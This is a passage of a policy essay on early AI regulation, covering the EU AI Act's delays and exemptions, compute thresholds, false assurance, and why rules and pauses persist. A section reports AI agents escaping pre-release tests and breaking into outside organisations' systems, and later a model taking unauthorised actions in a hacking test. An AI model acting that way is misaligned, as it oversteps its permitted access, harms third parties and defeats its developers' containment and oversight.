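When the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's "high risk" rules in November 2025, Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025) described the move as partly an attempt to "head off criticism from Big Tech". Verdict (2025) reported that the US government had lobbied against the voluntary code that accompanies the Act, that President Trump had threatened tariffs over European technology rules, and that technology companies had spent more than €151 million on lobbying in Brussels that year. The spending figure came from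 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, whose *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) traces the industry's influence on the proposals article by article.

Both explanations are probably right. The missing standards explain why the EU had to act, but they did not force a delay, because the Act already allowed the Commission to write its own specifications if the standards bodies were late. Pressure from companies and Washington helps to explain why the EU preferred to postpone, although the evidence for this is circumstantial. It shows only that lobbyists asked for a delay and the EU granted one.

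According to Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), the Commission first wanted to link the start of the duties to the arrival of standards and other guidance, with a maximum delay of 16 months. Legislators replaced this with fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Companies can plan around a fixed date, but the duties will start in December 2027 even if the standards are still missing, and no sooner if the standards arrive early.

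The EU had demanded certain qualities from AI systems before engineers agreed on how to test for them, which supports the critics' claim that legislators knew too little when they wrote the rule. But the drafters knew the tests weren't settled and deliberately left them to specialists, though they misjudged how long the work would take. None of this shows that the high-risk list was aimed at the wrong uses. Nobody in the negotiations had found that automated hiring, for example, is harmless.

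The Omnibus did correct some rules that were aimed at the wrong feature. The European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which could have made a product high-risk even if its AI only added convenience. They also softened a duty on almost every company to train its staff in AI, because a strict version did not suit all of them. The EU made these corrections before the high-risk duties had applied to anyone, so the mistakes did little harm, but the EU has still learned nothing from enforcing those duties.

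### Agents that escape before release

In the summer and early autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each disclosed that an AI model had got into other organisations' computer systems during a test. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini each reached three outside organisations. The companies had not yet released some of these models to the public, and it is unclear whether the AI Act applies to unreleased models. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the legal scholar Gianmarco Gori describes the Act as "product legislation", built around the moment when a company puts something on the market or into service.

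The Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development on any model before it goes on the market or into service.

The research exemption is probably too narrow to help a large AI company much. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that science must be the model's only purpose, and that the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. He illustrates the distinction with EU chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work with less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions. A model that its developer also plans to sell is unlikely to qualify, and an agent that has broken into another company is not operating under controlled conditions.

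The testing exemption is more useful to developers. On Pistillo's reading, the Act begins to apply once a company's own staff put a model to work inside a system, even if no customer ever sees it, and tests before that point are exempt. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases. It cites OpenAI's technical report as finding that a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach. The Act probably applied to that model if OpenAI's staff were already using it in their work, but may not have if they were still testing it before first use.

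The testing exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, in order to gather data. An escape is hard to fit into that definition, even if the system breaks into a real company. The drafters had in mind a company that chooses when to take a system out of the laboratory.

The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. By that reading, OpenAI could have broken the law by assessing its risks badly during internal research, whatever the status of the test itself. This argument is strongest for a model that the company later sells. If the company never sells it, somebody still has to show that the Act covered the model.

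The dispute is unresolved. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave documents to the EU's AI Office. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that in early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. Publicly, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

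*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, warning that the Act can apply to ordinary university work and arguing that in many cases the Act fails to account for how AI research is done. The exemptions may well be too narrow for universities and too wide for the largest developers. They depend on the purpose of the work and on whether a model is in use yet, whereas the danger of a model escaping depends on what it can do and how well its developer has contained it. The Act may therefore cover a student's harmless model while exempting a far more capable one that is still being tested.

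The Act's reach is in doubt, but it gave officials powers they had lacked. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until 2 August 2026, days after the first reports of the Hugging Face breach, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Without those powers, the Commission would have had to rely on whatever the companies chose to provide. The duty to report incidents has also been useful, if only because it exposed a lapse. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

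It is less certain whether these powers can prevent the next escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that restricting a model's sale is one of the strongest tools in the Act, but that a company can respond that it has shut that model down and is using another. He suggested that regulators spell out what else they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has fixed the problem, which would address containment directly.

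### Where the compute thresholds came from

Legislators also needed a way to identify the few general-purpose models that might be dangerous, and they chose the amount of computation used in training. For a language model, that amount is roughly six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

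Compute has practical advantages as a proxy. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, an inspector can check it against hardware records, and a start-up will not reach 10^25 operations by accident. Bigger training runs had also produced better models fairly reliably. But legislators are worried about particular abilities, and Kolt and colleagues note that these can appear suddenly, even though more compute predictably improves a model's average performance at predicting text.

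The US and EU compute thresholds were set relative to the models of the time, not from a measurement of danger. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No known model had reached that level, so the duty would apply only to later ones. That December, EU negotiators chose 10^25, which the Commission said at the time would cover OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, the most advanced models then available. Llama 3.1 later fell between the two thresholds.

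President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but state laws still use its threshold of 10^26 operations. California's legislature had put it in SB 1047, the bill that Dean Ball opposed in 2024, and used it again in SB 53, which became law in 2025. New York's RAISE Act uses it too. Biden's order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, since a small model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen, but SB 53 has no separate threshold for such models.

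### Which laws miss a frontier model below 10^26

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. If he is right, some of the world's most capable models fall below the threshold that American legislators set to identify such models, and outsiders have been poor at judging which models fall below it.

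Kaplan's statement does not give a figure for each model, so the table takes a hypothetical leading model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations.

| Rule | Main test | Other ways to be covered | Does it cover the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic-risk duties) | Capabilities that match the most advanced models, presumed above 10^25 | Commission decision based on capabilities or reach | Yes |
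| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | None | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | More than 10^26, at a computing cost above $100 million | Distilled from a covered model, at a computing cost above $5 million | Only if distilled |
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | More than 10^26 | More than 10^23, if trained mainly on biological sequences | No, unless mainly biological |

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger one. It is a common way to get strong performance cheaply, so New York's legislators closed a gap that California's left open. (The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it closer to SB 53.)

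California's SB 53 leaves a wide gap. A company that has trained a model above the 10^26 threshold need not publish the required safety report for its models below that threshold. A company that keeps every model below it is outside the law, however capable the models are and however much money the company makes. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but a less careful company could choose not to. Ball's preferred approach, which covers large developers as organisations, would avoid this problem, although legislators would still have to choose a measure of size.

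The totals also depend on what developers count. SB 53 includes computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a series of upgrades to one model could eventually make it exceed the threshold. The AI Act's preamble also includes computing used to generate artificial training data. A company could therefore honestly report a higher total for the same model under the AI Act than under SB 53.

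California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally, as Pistillo notes, but its compute threshold would exclude a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations. The EU's threshold would cover that model, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies before release. If a capable model of that size escaped while still in testing, it could fall outside both laws.

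### How a compute threshold ages

People who criticised these thresholds in 2023 often expected them to become too broad. Kolt and colleagues report that the compute used to train AI models grew four to five times a year between 2010 and 2024. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10^25 operations. After three more years of growth at that rate, the largest training runs would have used between 1.3 × 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27 operations, and many ordinary models would also have passed 10^26.

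Better methods have the opposite effect. Suppose engineers learn each year to get the same performance from a third of the computation. A model that would have needed 10^26 operations in late 2023 needs only about 4 × 10^24 three years later, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. The same threshold can therefore cover a large model that was trained badly and miss a smaller one that was trained well.

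Training compute also leaves out the computing done after training. Reasoning models gain abilities by working for longer on each question, and Kolt and colleagues describe some of these gains as qualitatively new. A customer with a large budget can therefore get more out of a model than a regulator would expect from its training compute.

The EU's rules handle much of this well, at least on paper. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the Commission may change the threshold to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on its test results, data, number of users and other criteria, and a developer above the threshold may argue that its model poses no such risk. The EU threshold is therefore a presumption that either side can challenge. In California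 the threshold is part of the definition itself, and although officials must recommend updates every year from 2027, only the legislature can make them.

Officials have to notice a model before they can designate it. This is harder when the model is below the threshold, because the duty to notify the Commission applies only to models that meet the threshold. Kolt and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the Act's list of high-risk uses. The Commission can change the list, but nobody has said what evidence would lead it to do so.

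A more general reply is that a rough proxy can be much better than none. Suppose ten AI models in a thousand are dangerous and a regulator can examine only ten a year. If it picks them at random, it will find a dangerous one about once in ten years. If it picks them by compute and three of the ten turn out to be dangerous, it has found thirty times as many as it would at random, even though it missed the other seven. A rough rule can also be in place early. Kolt and colleagues compare this with closing borders in a pandemic, which does more good early, when officials know little, than later, when they know more but the disease has spread.

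### False assurance

In that example, seven dangerous models go unexamined, as they would without the rule. But a weak rule can be worse than none if people mistake compliance for safety (false assurance) and drop precautions they would otherwise have taken.

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, said he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 partly because it regulated only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security about controlling this fast-moving technology", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations.

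The best evidence of false assurance comes from outside AI. Between 2000 and 2014 the EU cut its limit on nitrogen oxide emissions from new diesel cars by about 85 per cent, and manufacturers passed the official laboratory test each time. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found from road measurements that real emissions had fallen by only about 40 per cent. Part of the gap was due to fraud, most famously at Volkswagen, but the test was also so unlike ordinary driving that a car could pass it and still be dirty. Meanwhile, governments kept favouring diesel for its fuel economy, believing that each new generation of cars was much cleaner.

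Voluntary labels can mislead in the same way. Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School found, in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (2009), that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The organisation behind the seal checked very little, and dubious sites had the most to gain from displaying it. A rival seal with stricter requirements did somewhat better, so the harm seems to come more from lax checking than from labels themselves.

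The evidence on AI is much thinner. In September 2026 a journalist asked the Commission about Dario Amodei's proposal to slow AI development, and a spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Soares reported that experts disagreed at the time about whether the law covered the tests in which agents had escaped. This is close to false assurance, because an official used the existence of a law to dismiss calls for new safeguards. But the AI Office did not act as though the problem were solved, and within weeks it was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for more information.

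Both companies had also signed the EU's code of practice, promising to reassess risks after serious incidents and to add safeguards when risks became unacceptable. The escapes still happened, but no public evidence shows that anyone at the companies or in Brussels took fewer precautions because of the code, so it cannot be counted as false assurance.

The AI Act's vocabulary carries some risk of this kind. Customers may reasonably assume that a model not labelled as posing a "systemic risk" doesn't pose one, when all they know is that nobody has classified it that way. Compute is a crude measure, but it is adequate if regulators use it only to decide which models to examine first. Excusing a model from testing because its compute is low makes sense only if compute closely tracks danger, and by Kaplan's account it no longer tracks even capability very well.

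## Why early rules persist, and when they are changed

A rule aimed at the wrong feature does lasting damage only if it stays in force after people discover the mistake. Some mistaken rules are changed quickly. The EU, for example, changed parts of its AI Act eight months after the Commission proposed the changes. Others last for decades, for reasons that differ from case to case.

### What keeps a mistaken rule in force

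Repealing a law usually takes as many votes as passing it. In the United States, a repeal bill needs the support of a committee, the House, usually 60 of the 100 senators, and the president. If it had an independent 70 per cent chance of clearing each of these four steps, it would become law about one time in four. The same obstacles stop many early rules from passing. Those that do pass often follow an accident or a scandal, and by the time there is evidence against them, legislators are no longer under comparable pressure to act.

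The American ban on food additives that cause cancer has persisted for decades after officials understood its problems, because only Congress can change it. Congress passed the ban in 1958, covering additives that cause cancer in people or animals at any dose, and extended it to colourings two years later. Chemists then learned to detect much smaller traces, and toxicologists found that many substances cause cancer in rodents at huge doses. In the 1980s the FDA tried to approve a cosmetic dye whose lifetime cancer risk it put at no more than 1 in 19 billion, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the law allowed no exception for such small risks. Congress exempted pesticide residues in 1996 but left the rest of the ban alone. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a food dye, because it causes cancer in male rats, although the agency said that the mechanism does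 not occur in humans.

Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may defend it even if they once opposed it. By 2018, American power companies had spent more than $18 billion to meet federal limits on mercury pollution. When the Trump administration moved to undermine the legal basis for those limits, the companies' trade associations asked it to leave them in place. The companies had already spent the money, and many utilities needed the limits to justify charging customers for the equipment. Companies would have the same reason to defend a mistaken rule, though the mercury limits were not a mistake.

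Compliance costs can also weaken smaller rivals. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 per cent and the market for those suppliers became 17 per cent more concentrated. AI companies have so far mostly lobbied to weaken or delay European rules, as one would expect before they have spent much on compliance.

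Officials have their own reason to be cautious, because the public can see the people harmed by a product that officials allowed, but rarely the people whom a banned product would have helped. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, said he could not find any case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count.

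Suppose the benefit of a technology if it works equals the harm if it fails. Society gains from allowing it if the chance of failure is below 50 per cent. An official who gets ten times as much blame for a harm as credit for an equal benefit will allow it only if that chance is below about 9 per cent. If new evidence cuts the chance of failure from 60 per cent to 15 per cent, society would gain from lifting a ban, but the official still has no reason to lift it. This bias weakens when the people who lose from a restriction organise. AIDS patients protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988, and within four years the agency had created a faster route to approval for drugs against serious diseases.

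A ban can also make a field disreputable. Funders avoid it and students choose other subjects, which leaves fewer people who could test the rule or whose careers would benefit from changing it. This may have happened to clinical research on psychedelics.

### The supersonic speed limit

An aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave along the ground, which people hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the US government had military jets make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months to see how residents would react. About a quarter of them said they could never learn to live with the booms. In 1968 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to control aircraft noise, including booms. In 1971 Congress stopped funding Boeing's planned supersonic airliner.

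In April 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying over the United States faster than Mach 1, the speed of sound, without special authorisation. The rule set no limit on noise, but this made little difference at the time because every large aircraft that flew well above Mach 1 made a loud boom. Concorde's boom measured about 105 decibels on the perceived-loudness scale NASA now uses.

Engineers already had reason to think that supersonic flight might not have to be loud. In 1972 Richard Seebass and Albert George published a theory of how designers could soften the boom by changing an aircraft's shape. At speeds slightly above Mach 1, and in the right weather, the shock wave also bends upwards before it reaches the ground, so people below hear nothing. The speed limit barred airlines from offering supersonic flights, however quiet they were.

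Under the 1973 rule, a manufacturer could get permission to exceed Mach 1 in designated test areas, including for work on reducing the boom. But it could not sell the resulting aircraft for a route such as New York to Los Angeles, so it had little reason to do the work. British Airways and Air France flew their 14 Concordes supersonically over the ocean until 2003.

To replace the speed limit with a noise limit, the FAA needed to know how loud a boom people would tolerate day after day. The Oklahoma City results covered only loud booms. Learning how people would react to quieter ones required flying a quiet supersonic aircraft over towns and asking the residents. No such aircraft existed, and companies were reluctant to build one without knowing how much noise the FAA would allow.

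The government eventually paid for research to break this circle. In 2003, test flights of a fighter jet with a reshaped nose confirmed that an aircraft's shape could soften its boom. In 2018, NASA flew another fighter in special dives near Galveston, Texas, to produce quieter thumps, and surveyed about 500 residents. That year it also gave Lockheed Martin a $247.5 million contract to build the X-59, a long, thin, single-seat research aircraft. The X-59 is meant to fly at Mach 1.4 with a thump of about 75 decibels. As a rule of thumb, people hear a ten-decibel drop as a halving of loudness, so the thump would sound about an eighth as loud as Concorde's boom. The X-59 first flew in October 2025. NASA plans to fly it over several American communities, survey the people below, and give the results to US and international regulators.

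The order to change the rule came before any of those surveys. In early 2025 Boom Supersonic, a Colorado start-up that wants to build an airliner, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. The company pressed for repeal, and in June President Trump ordered the FAA to remove the speed limit within 180 days and set an interim noise standard. The order also gave the agency 24 months to finish permanent noise rules for certifying supersonic aircraft. An executive order cannot repeal a regulation by itself, so the 52-year-old limit stayed in force while the FAA worked on its replacement.

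A company with a product to sell and a sympathetic president got the process moving before the evidence on public tolerance had been collected. Nobody knows how much noise people will accept, which is why the FAA once chose a speed limit and why it may now set the interim noise limit too high or too low.

It is uncertain how much the ban held back supersonic travel. Supersonic aircraft burn a lot of fuel, and oil prices rose sharply within a year of the ban, so airlines might have bought few of them anyway. Some supporters of the ban would have kept it even if they had known all this, because a boom disturbs everyone under the flight path for the benefit of a few passengers. The loss of knowledge is clearer, since more than 30 years passed between the theory of a softer boom and the first flight that confirmed it.

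### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone certain experiments until an international meeting could assess the risks.

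About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could restart if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, and that a few kinds of experiment should wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Scientists had to use one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories like those used for the deadliest viruses. For many experiments, they also had to use bacteria so weakened that they could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines bound scientists who took NIH money, and companies followed them voluntarily.

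Nobody had measured the dangers, so the containment levels were guesses, and some were burdensome. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to clone the human insulin gene had to travel to a British military laboratory with strict enough containment, and the experiment failed because of contamination. Genentech, a young California company, beat the team by building the gene from chemicals. The guidelines treated such synthetic DNA more leniently than human DNA.

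Evidence about the risks came in quickly. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, infectious disease specialists concluded that adding DNA to the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not turn it into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists also tested the original fear directly by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the viral DNA carried this way was far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and again in 1980, and by the early 1980s most experiments no longer needed its approval in advance.

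### Why one rule changed within three years

Congress does not explain why the FAA's supersonic limit went unchanged for decades longer than NIH's guidelines, although critics of early rules usually blame legislatures when bad ones survive. The FAA wrote the limit and could have amended it without a vote in Congress, just as NIH could amend its guidelines. The FAA's procedure was slower because it had to publish a proposal, take comments and be ready to defend the result in court. NIH also consulted the public, but it had a standing committee that met several times a year and could change the rules for one category of experiment at a time. These procedural differences might account for a few years of the fifty-year gap, but hardly all of it.

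The recombinant DNA guidelines nearly became much harder to change. In 1977, members of Congress introduced about a dozen bills to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into a statute, the experiments would probably have reached the same results on the same schedule, but NIH could not have changed the levels in response without Congress.

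The larger difference is that research continued under the guidelines but largely stopped under the speed limit. Scientists did thousands of permitted experiments, each adding a little to the record of safety, and a laboratory could test the most worrying scenario in mice. Testing whether a town will accept quiet booms takes an aircraft that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. NIH needed to know whether something was dangerous, whereas the FAA needed to know what people would tolerate, which it could not learn in a laboratory.

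Hundreds of biologists also wanted the guidelines relaxed, and they had the expertise to argue for this and seats on the committee that advised NIH. No American company was building a supersonic airliner after 1971, so hardly anyone stood to gain much from changing the limit until start-ups appeared in the 2010s.

This close relationship between the rule-makers and the researchers is also the weak point of the recombinant DNA case, because the people who judged the evidence wanted to do the experiments. Decades of safe work suggest they were right to loosen the rules, but people in the same position could loosen a rule too early if the evidence were worse. Partly for this reason, the government added more people from outside science to the committee in 1978.

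### Whether an AI pause would end

On these criteria, an AI pause looks unlikely to last through neglect, because AI companies would have an enormous interest in ending it and experts to argue their case. But officials would have a reason to keep it, since whoever ended it would be blamed for whatever followed. The pause's effect on research would depend on what it forbids.

Bostrom thinks hyperbolic discounting, the habit of giving imminent harms extra weight, could postpone a launch again and again. He gives the example of a swimmer who decides to go in and then balks at the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain this only if the swimmer discounted the future by about 50 per cent a minute.

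This could postpone a launch, as a small example shows. Suppose launching superintelligence brings an immediate loss of 10, for the danger, and a gain of 30 five years later, and that people divide the value of anything *t* years away by 1 + *t*. A launch today is worth −10 + 30/6, or −5, so they refuse. A launch in ten years is worth −10/11 + 30/16, or about +1, so they schedule it. When the ten years are up, the launch is worth −5 again. In this example, any date more than 18 months away looks worthwhile, and the best date always seems to be nearly six years off. With a constant discount rate, a launch that looked worthwhile ten years ahead would still look worthwhile on the day.

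A pause can also become permanent without anyone changing their mind. Bostrom notes that the people who control the decision may usually be healthy and not very old, and may sensibly prefer to wait a few decades. By then, a younger group has replaced them and has its own reasons to wait. He relies on competition between developers to prevent this, and thinks a tightly enforced worldwide ban is the kind of pause most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue in any country.

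The record of past pauses gives some support to his view that the imposing authority matters.

| Pause | Imposed by | Planned end | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Scientists | An international meeting | 7 months |
| Experiments to make bird flu spread more easily, 2012 | Scientists | After 60 days | 1 year |
| US funding for similar work on flu and coronaviruses, 2014 | US government | A new policy for reviewing such work | 3 years |
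| EU approvals of genetically modified crops, 1998 | Member states | None | About 6 years |
| New nuclear plants in California, 1976 | State legislature | A proven federal method of disposing of the waste | Still in force in 2025 |

Five cases prove little, and they were chosen because they are well documented. But the scientists ended their pauses sooner than the governments did, although the flu researchers' pause lasted six times as long as they had announced. California's moratorium has lasted because its end depends on the federal government, which has never opened a permanent storage site for nuclear waste. Max Tegmark's proposed ban on superintelligence would likewise end only when scientists and the public agreed, which no single body could bring about.

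The AI companies' own pauses have been shorter still. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a government hacking test. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks in August. Both companies faced competition, so these cases fit Bostrom's expectation about competition and are weak evidence about a pause that binds everyone.

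Katja Grace, a researcher who has long studied the future of AI, thinks the fear of a permanent halt is close to absurd. She was writing in November 2026 about people around her, but her argument also applies to Bostrom's footnote. She argues that people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares those who worry about never restarting to a person on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. She also thinks they trust themselves too much and later generations too little, since they accept huge risks now rather than leave the decision to their successors.

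Grace fears too little AI regulation far more than too much. She groups badly designed rules with overly strict ones because she thinks they would mostly slow AI by accident.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a long time. Grace would count a 20-year halt as a success if it prevented extinction. In Bostrom's basic model, which counts only people now alive, about 39 per cent of them would die during those 20 years. Grace's argument also does not resolve the case of the changing decision-makers, who remember the technology but have good reasons to leave the launch to the next group. But for the pause to continue, competition and the promised benefits would have to fail as motives for generation after generation, and neither has failed for long in the cases above where a single body could lift the pause.

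Bad rules may do more than slow things down. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues for building the ability to restrain AI. He would like to see a good deal of restraint in an ideal world, but he worries that international restraint could concentrate power in a few hands or give ground to authoritarian governments, harms different in kind from a delay.

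Carlsmith also describes a practical obstacle to ending a pause. Governments could agree just to stop, which he calls "red-lighting". To restart safely, they would also need to agree on who tests new systems and who approves the next step, which he calls "green-lighting". A shared international body would struggle to do this testing and approval without access to each country's algorithms, which are valuable secrets. So governments may be able to stop before they have any agreed way to restart. But he does not think they could leave the question open for long, because researchers would keep improving algorithms out of sight, and the computing power that escaped the controls would become steadily more dangerous.

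### Restarting under worse conditions

A pause might leave things worse even after it ends. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht, who works on international AI policy, makes this argument against a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in 2026 to halt the building of data centres. He thinks AI is developing under unusually lucky conditions. Each advance needs about as much computing power as the industry has, so progress is gradual and regulators can track it. Several private companies compete to build the most advanced systems, and democracies control most of the supply chain. He fears that if the US stopped alone, money and talent would regroup in another country, outside the reach of democratic governments. Investors who had lost money might not return, and other governments would know from the start how much was at stake.

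He expects the United States to halt AI alone because voters who want to stop it over jobs, energy prices or dislike of technology companies far outnumber those worried about extinction. The larger group could pass a domestic ban before an election and leave the slow, difficult treaty for later.

This argument counts against a pause by one country, but it rests on the assumption that AI development resumes elsewhere, which makes a permanent halt less likely. Critics can fairly reply that a pause is meant to allow time for safety work, and that Leicht treats it as if it would only change the conditions of AI development at random. His fear is most plausible if the pause is long enough to break up the companies. A short pause that let them keep selling existing models would leave most of the industry intact.

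A pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026), goes further in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* and predicts that a pause now would mean superintelligence never arrives. The writer argues that investment drives most of AI's recent progress, that investors are easily frightened, and that once they withdrew, only the slow improvement of computer chips would be left to drive progress.

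Even slow improvement in chips would undo much of the damage from a pause. If a pause cut spending on the largest training runs to a tenth, and the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, developers could afford runs of the original size again in less than seven years. British AI went through a similar funding collapse. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report on AI for the government's research council, and most British universities lost their support for the field. Large-scale public funding returned in 1983, so researchers faced a long interruption but not a permanent one.

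Some advocates of a pause specify when development would resume. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) describes a leading company that stops work on capabilities, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its rivals do not follow. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the US is serious. If talks on an international slowdown failed, development would resume as slowly as the US could risk. Lifland was replying to Dario Amodei, who still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

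Under either plan, somebody has to decide that the attempt has failed, and negotiators can nearly always ask for another round. Irving admits that a conditional pause requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do, which companies rarely do. A company under commercial pressure is more likely to resume too soon than too late, though a government that had staked its reputation on the talks might well wait too long.

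### Whether an early pause makes later ones harder

Bostrom's first worry was that people would see an early pause as pointless and refuse a later one. He adds that even a failed campaign for a pause can do harm, because those who gave the warning lose credibility if nobody pauses and no catastrophe follows. Carlsmith likewise fears a backlash if restraint is badly run and brings no gain in safety. Leicht thinks the backlash has begun. Moderate Democrats attacked the Sanders bill within hours, and he expects politicians to start condemning a pause as an easy way to show that they are not against technology.

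Advocates of an early pause reply that pausing once would make it easier to pause again, because officials would learn how to check that companies had stopped, and a public that thinks AI is beyond anyone's control would see that it isn't. Advocates also doubt that anyone can stop at the last safe moment, because agreement takes time and models keep improving meanwhile.

The history of AI so far does not support the fear that a failed campaign will weaken later ones. The open letter of 2023 called for a six-month pause, but no company paused, and no catastrophe followed. Three years later, members of Congress had proposed a moratorium, two leading companies had paused some of their training, and Amodei, who had seen little point in the 2023 proposal, was calling for slower development. New evidence of danger seems to have mattered more than the letter's failure. But the ignored letter placed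 no burden on the public, so it is weak evidence of what a real pause would do.

The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA paused research over a danger that turned out to be very small. Some scientists, including James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for it, came to regard it as a mistake. Yet biologists remained willing to pause their work. Flu researchers did so in 2012, and in 2015 Paul Berg and other veterans of the Asilomar conference used the moratorium as a precedent when they urged scientists not to edit the genes of human embryos for use in pregnancies until the risks were better understood.

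Evidence from warnings to the general public is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes kill more people in parts of the US where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A moderately higher rate of false alarms (one standard deviation) was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. But Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that most residents of the Carolinas who had lived through unnecessary hurricane evacuations in 1996 were still willing to leave the next time.

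Restrictions can reduce public goodwill even when the danger is real. By September 2021, after a year and a half of Covid-19 measures that closed schools and businesses, at least 26 US states had passed laws that weakened the powers of public-health officials. A pause in training new AI models would disrupt daily life much less if people could keep using the old ones, so the public would probably resent it less, though investors would probably resent it more.

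Whether the loss of trust matters depends on how much more a late pause would achieve than an early one. On the schedule in Bostrom's five-year scenario, a nine-month pause today lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 4 per cent in relative terms, while a nine-month pause just after a capable system arrives lowers it by 39 per cent. Suppose there is an even chance that people will agree to the late pause. Counting only the risk of catastrophe, the early pause then does more harm than good if it reduces that chance by more than about 8 percentage points, which is a small loss of trust. But if research on today's models already lowers the risk by 25 per cent a year, the early pause is worth having even if it rules out the late one.

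## Rules that produce knowledge

An information-forcing rule requires those who know about a risk, or could find out, to test for it, record it or report it. The companies that make a technology often know more about its dangers than anyone else and have the least to gain from telling others. If nobody makes them look for a risk or report it, outsiders may stay ignorant for decades. Critics of early rules usually assume instead that people will learn about a technology if the government leaves it alone.

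### What it pays to find out

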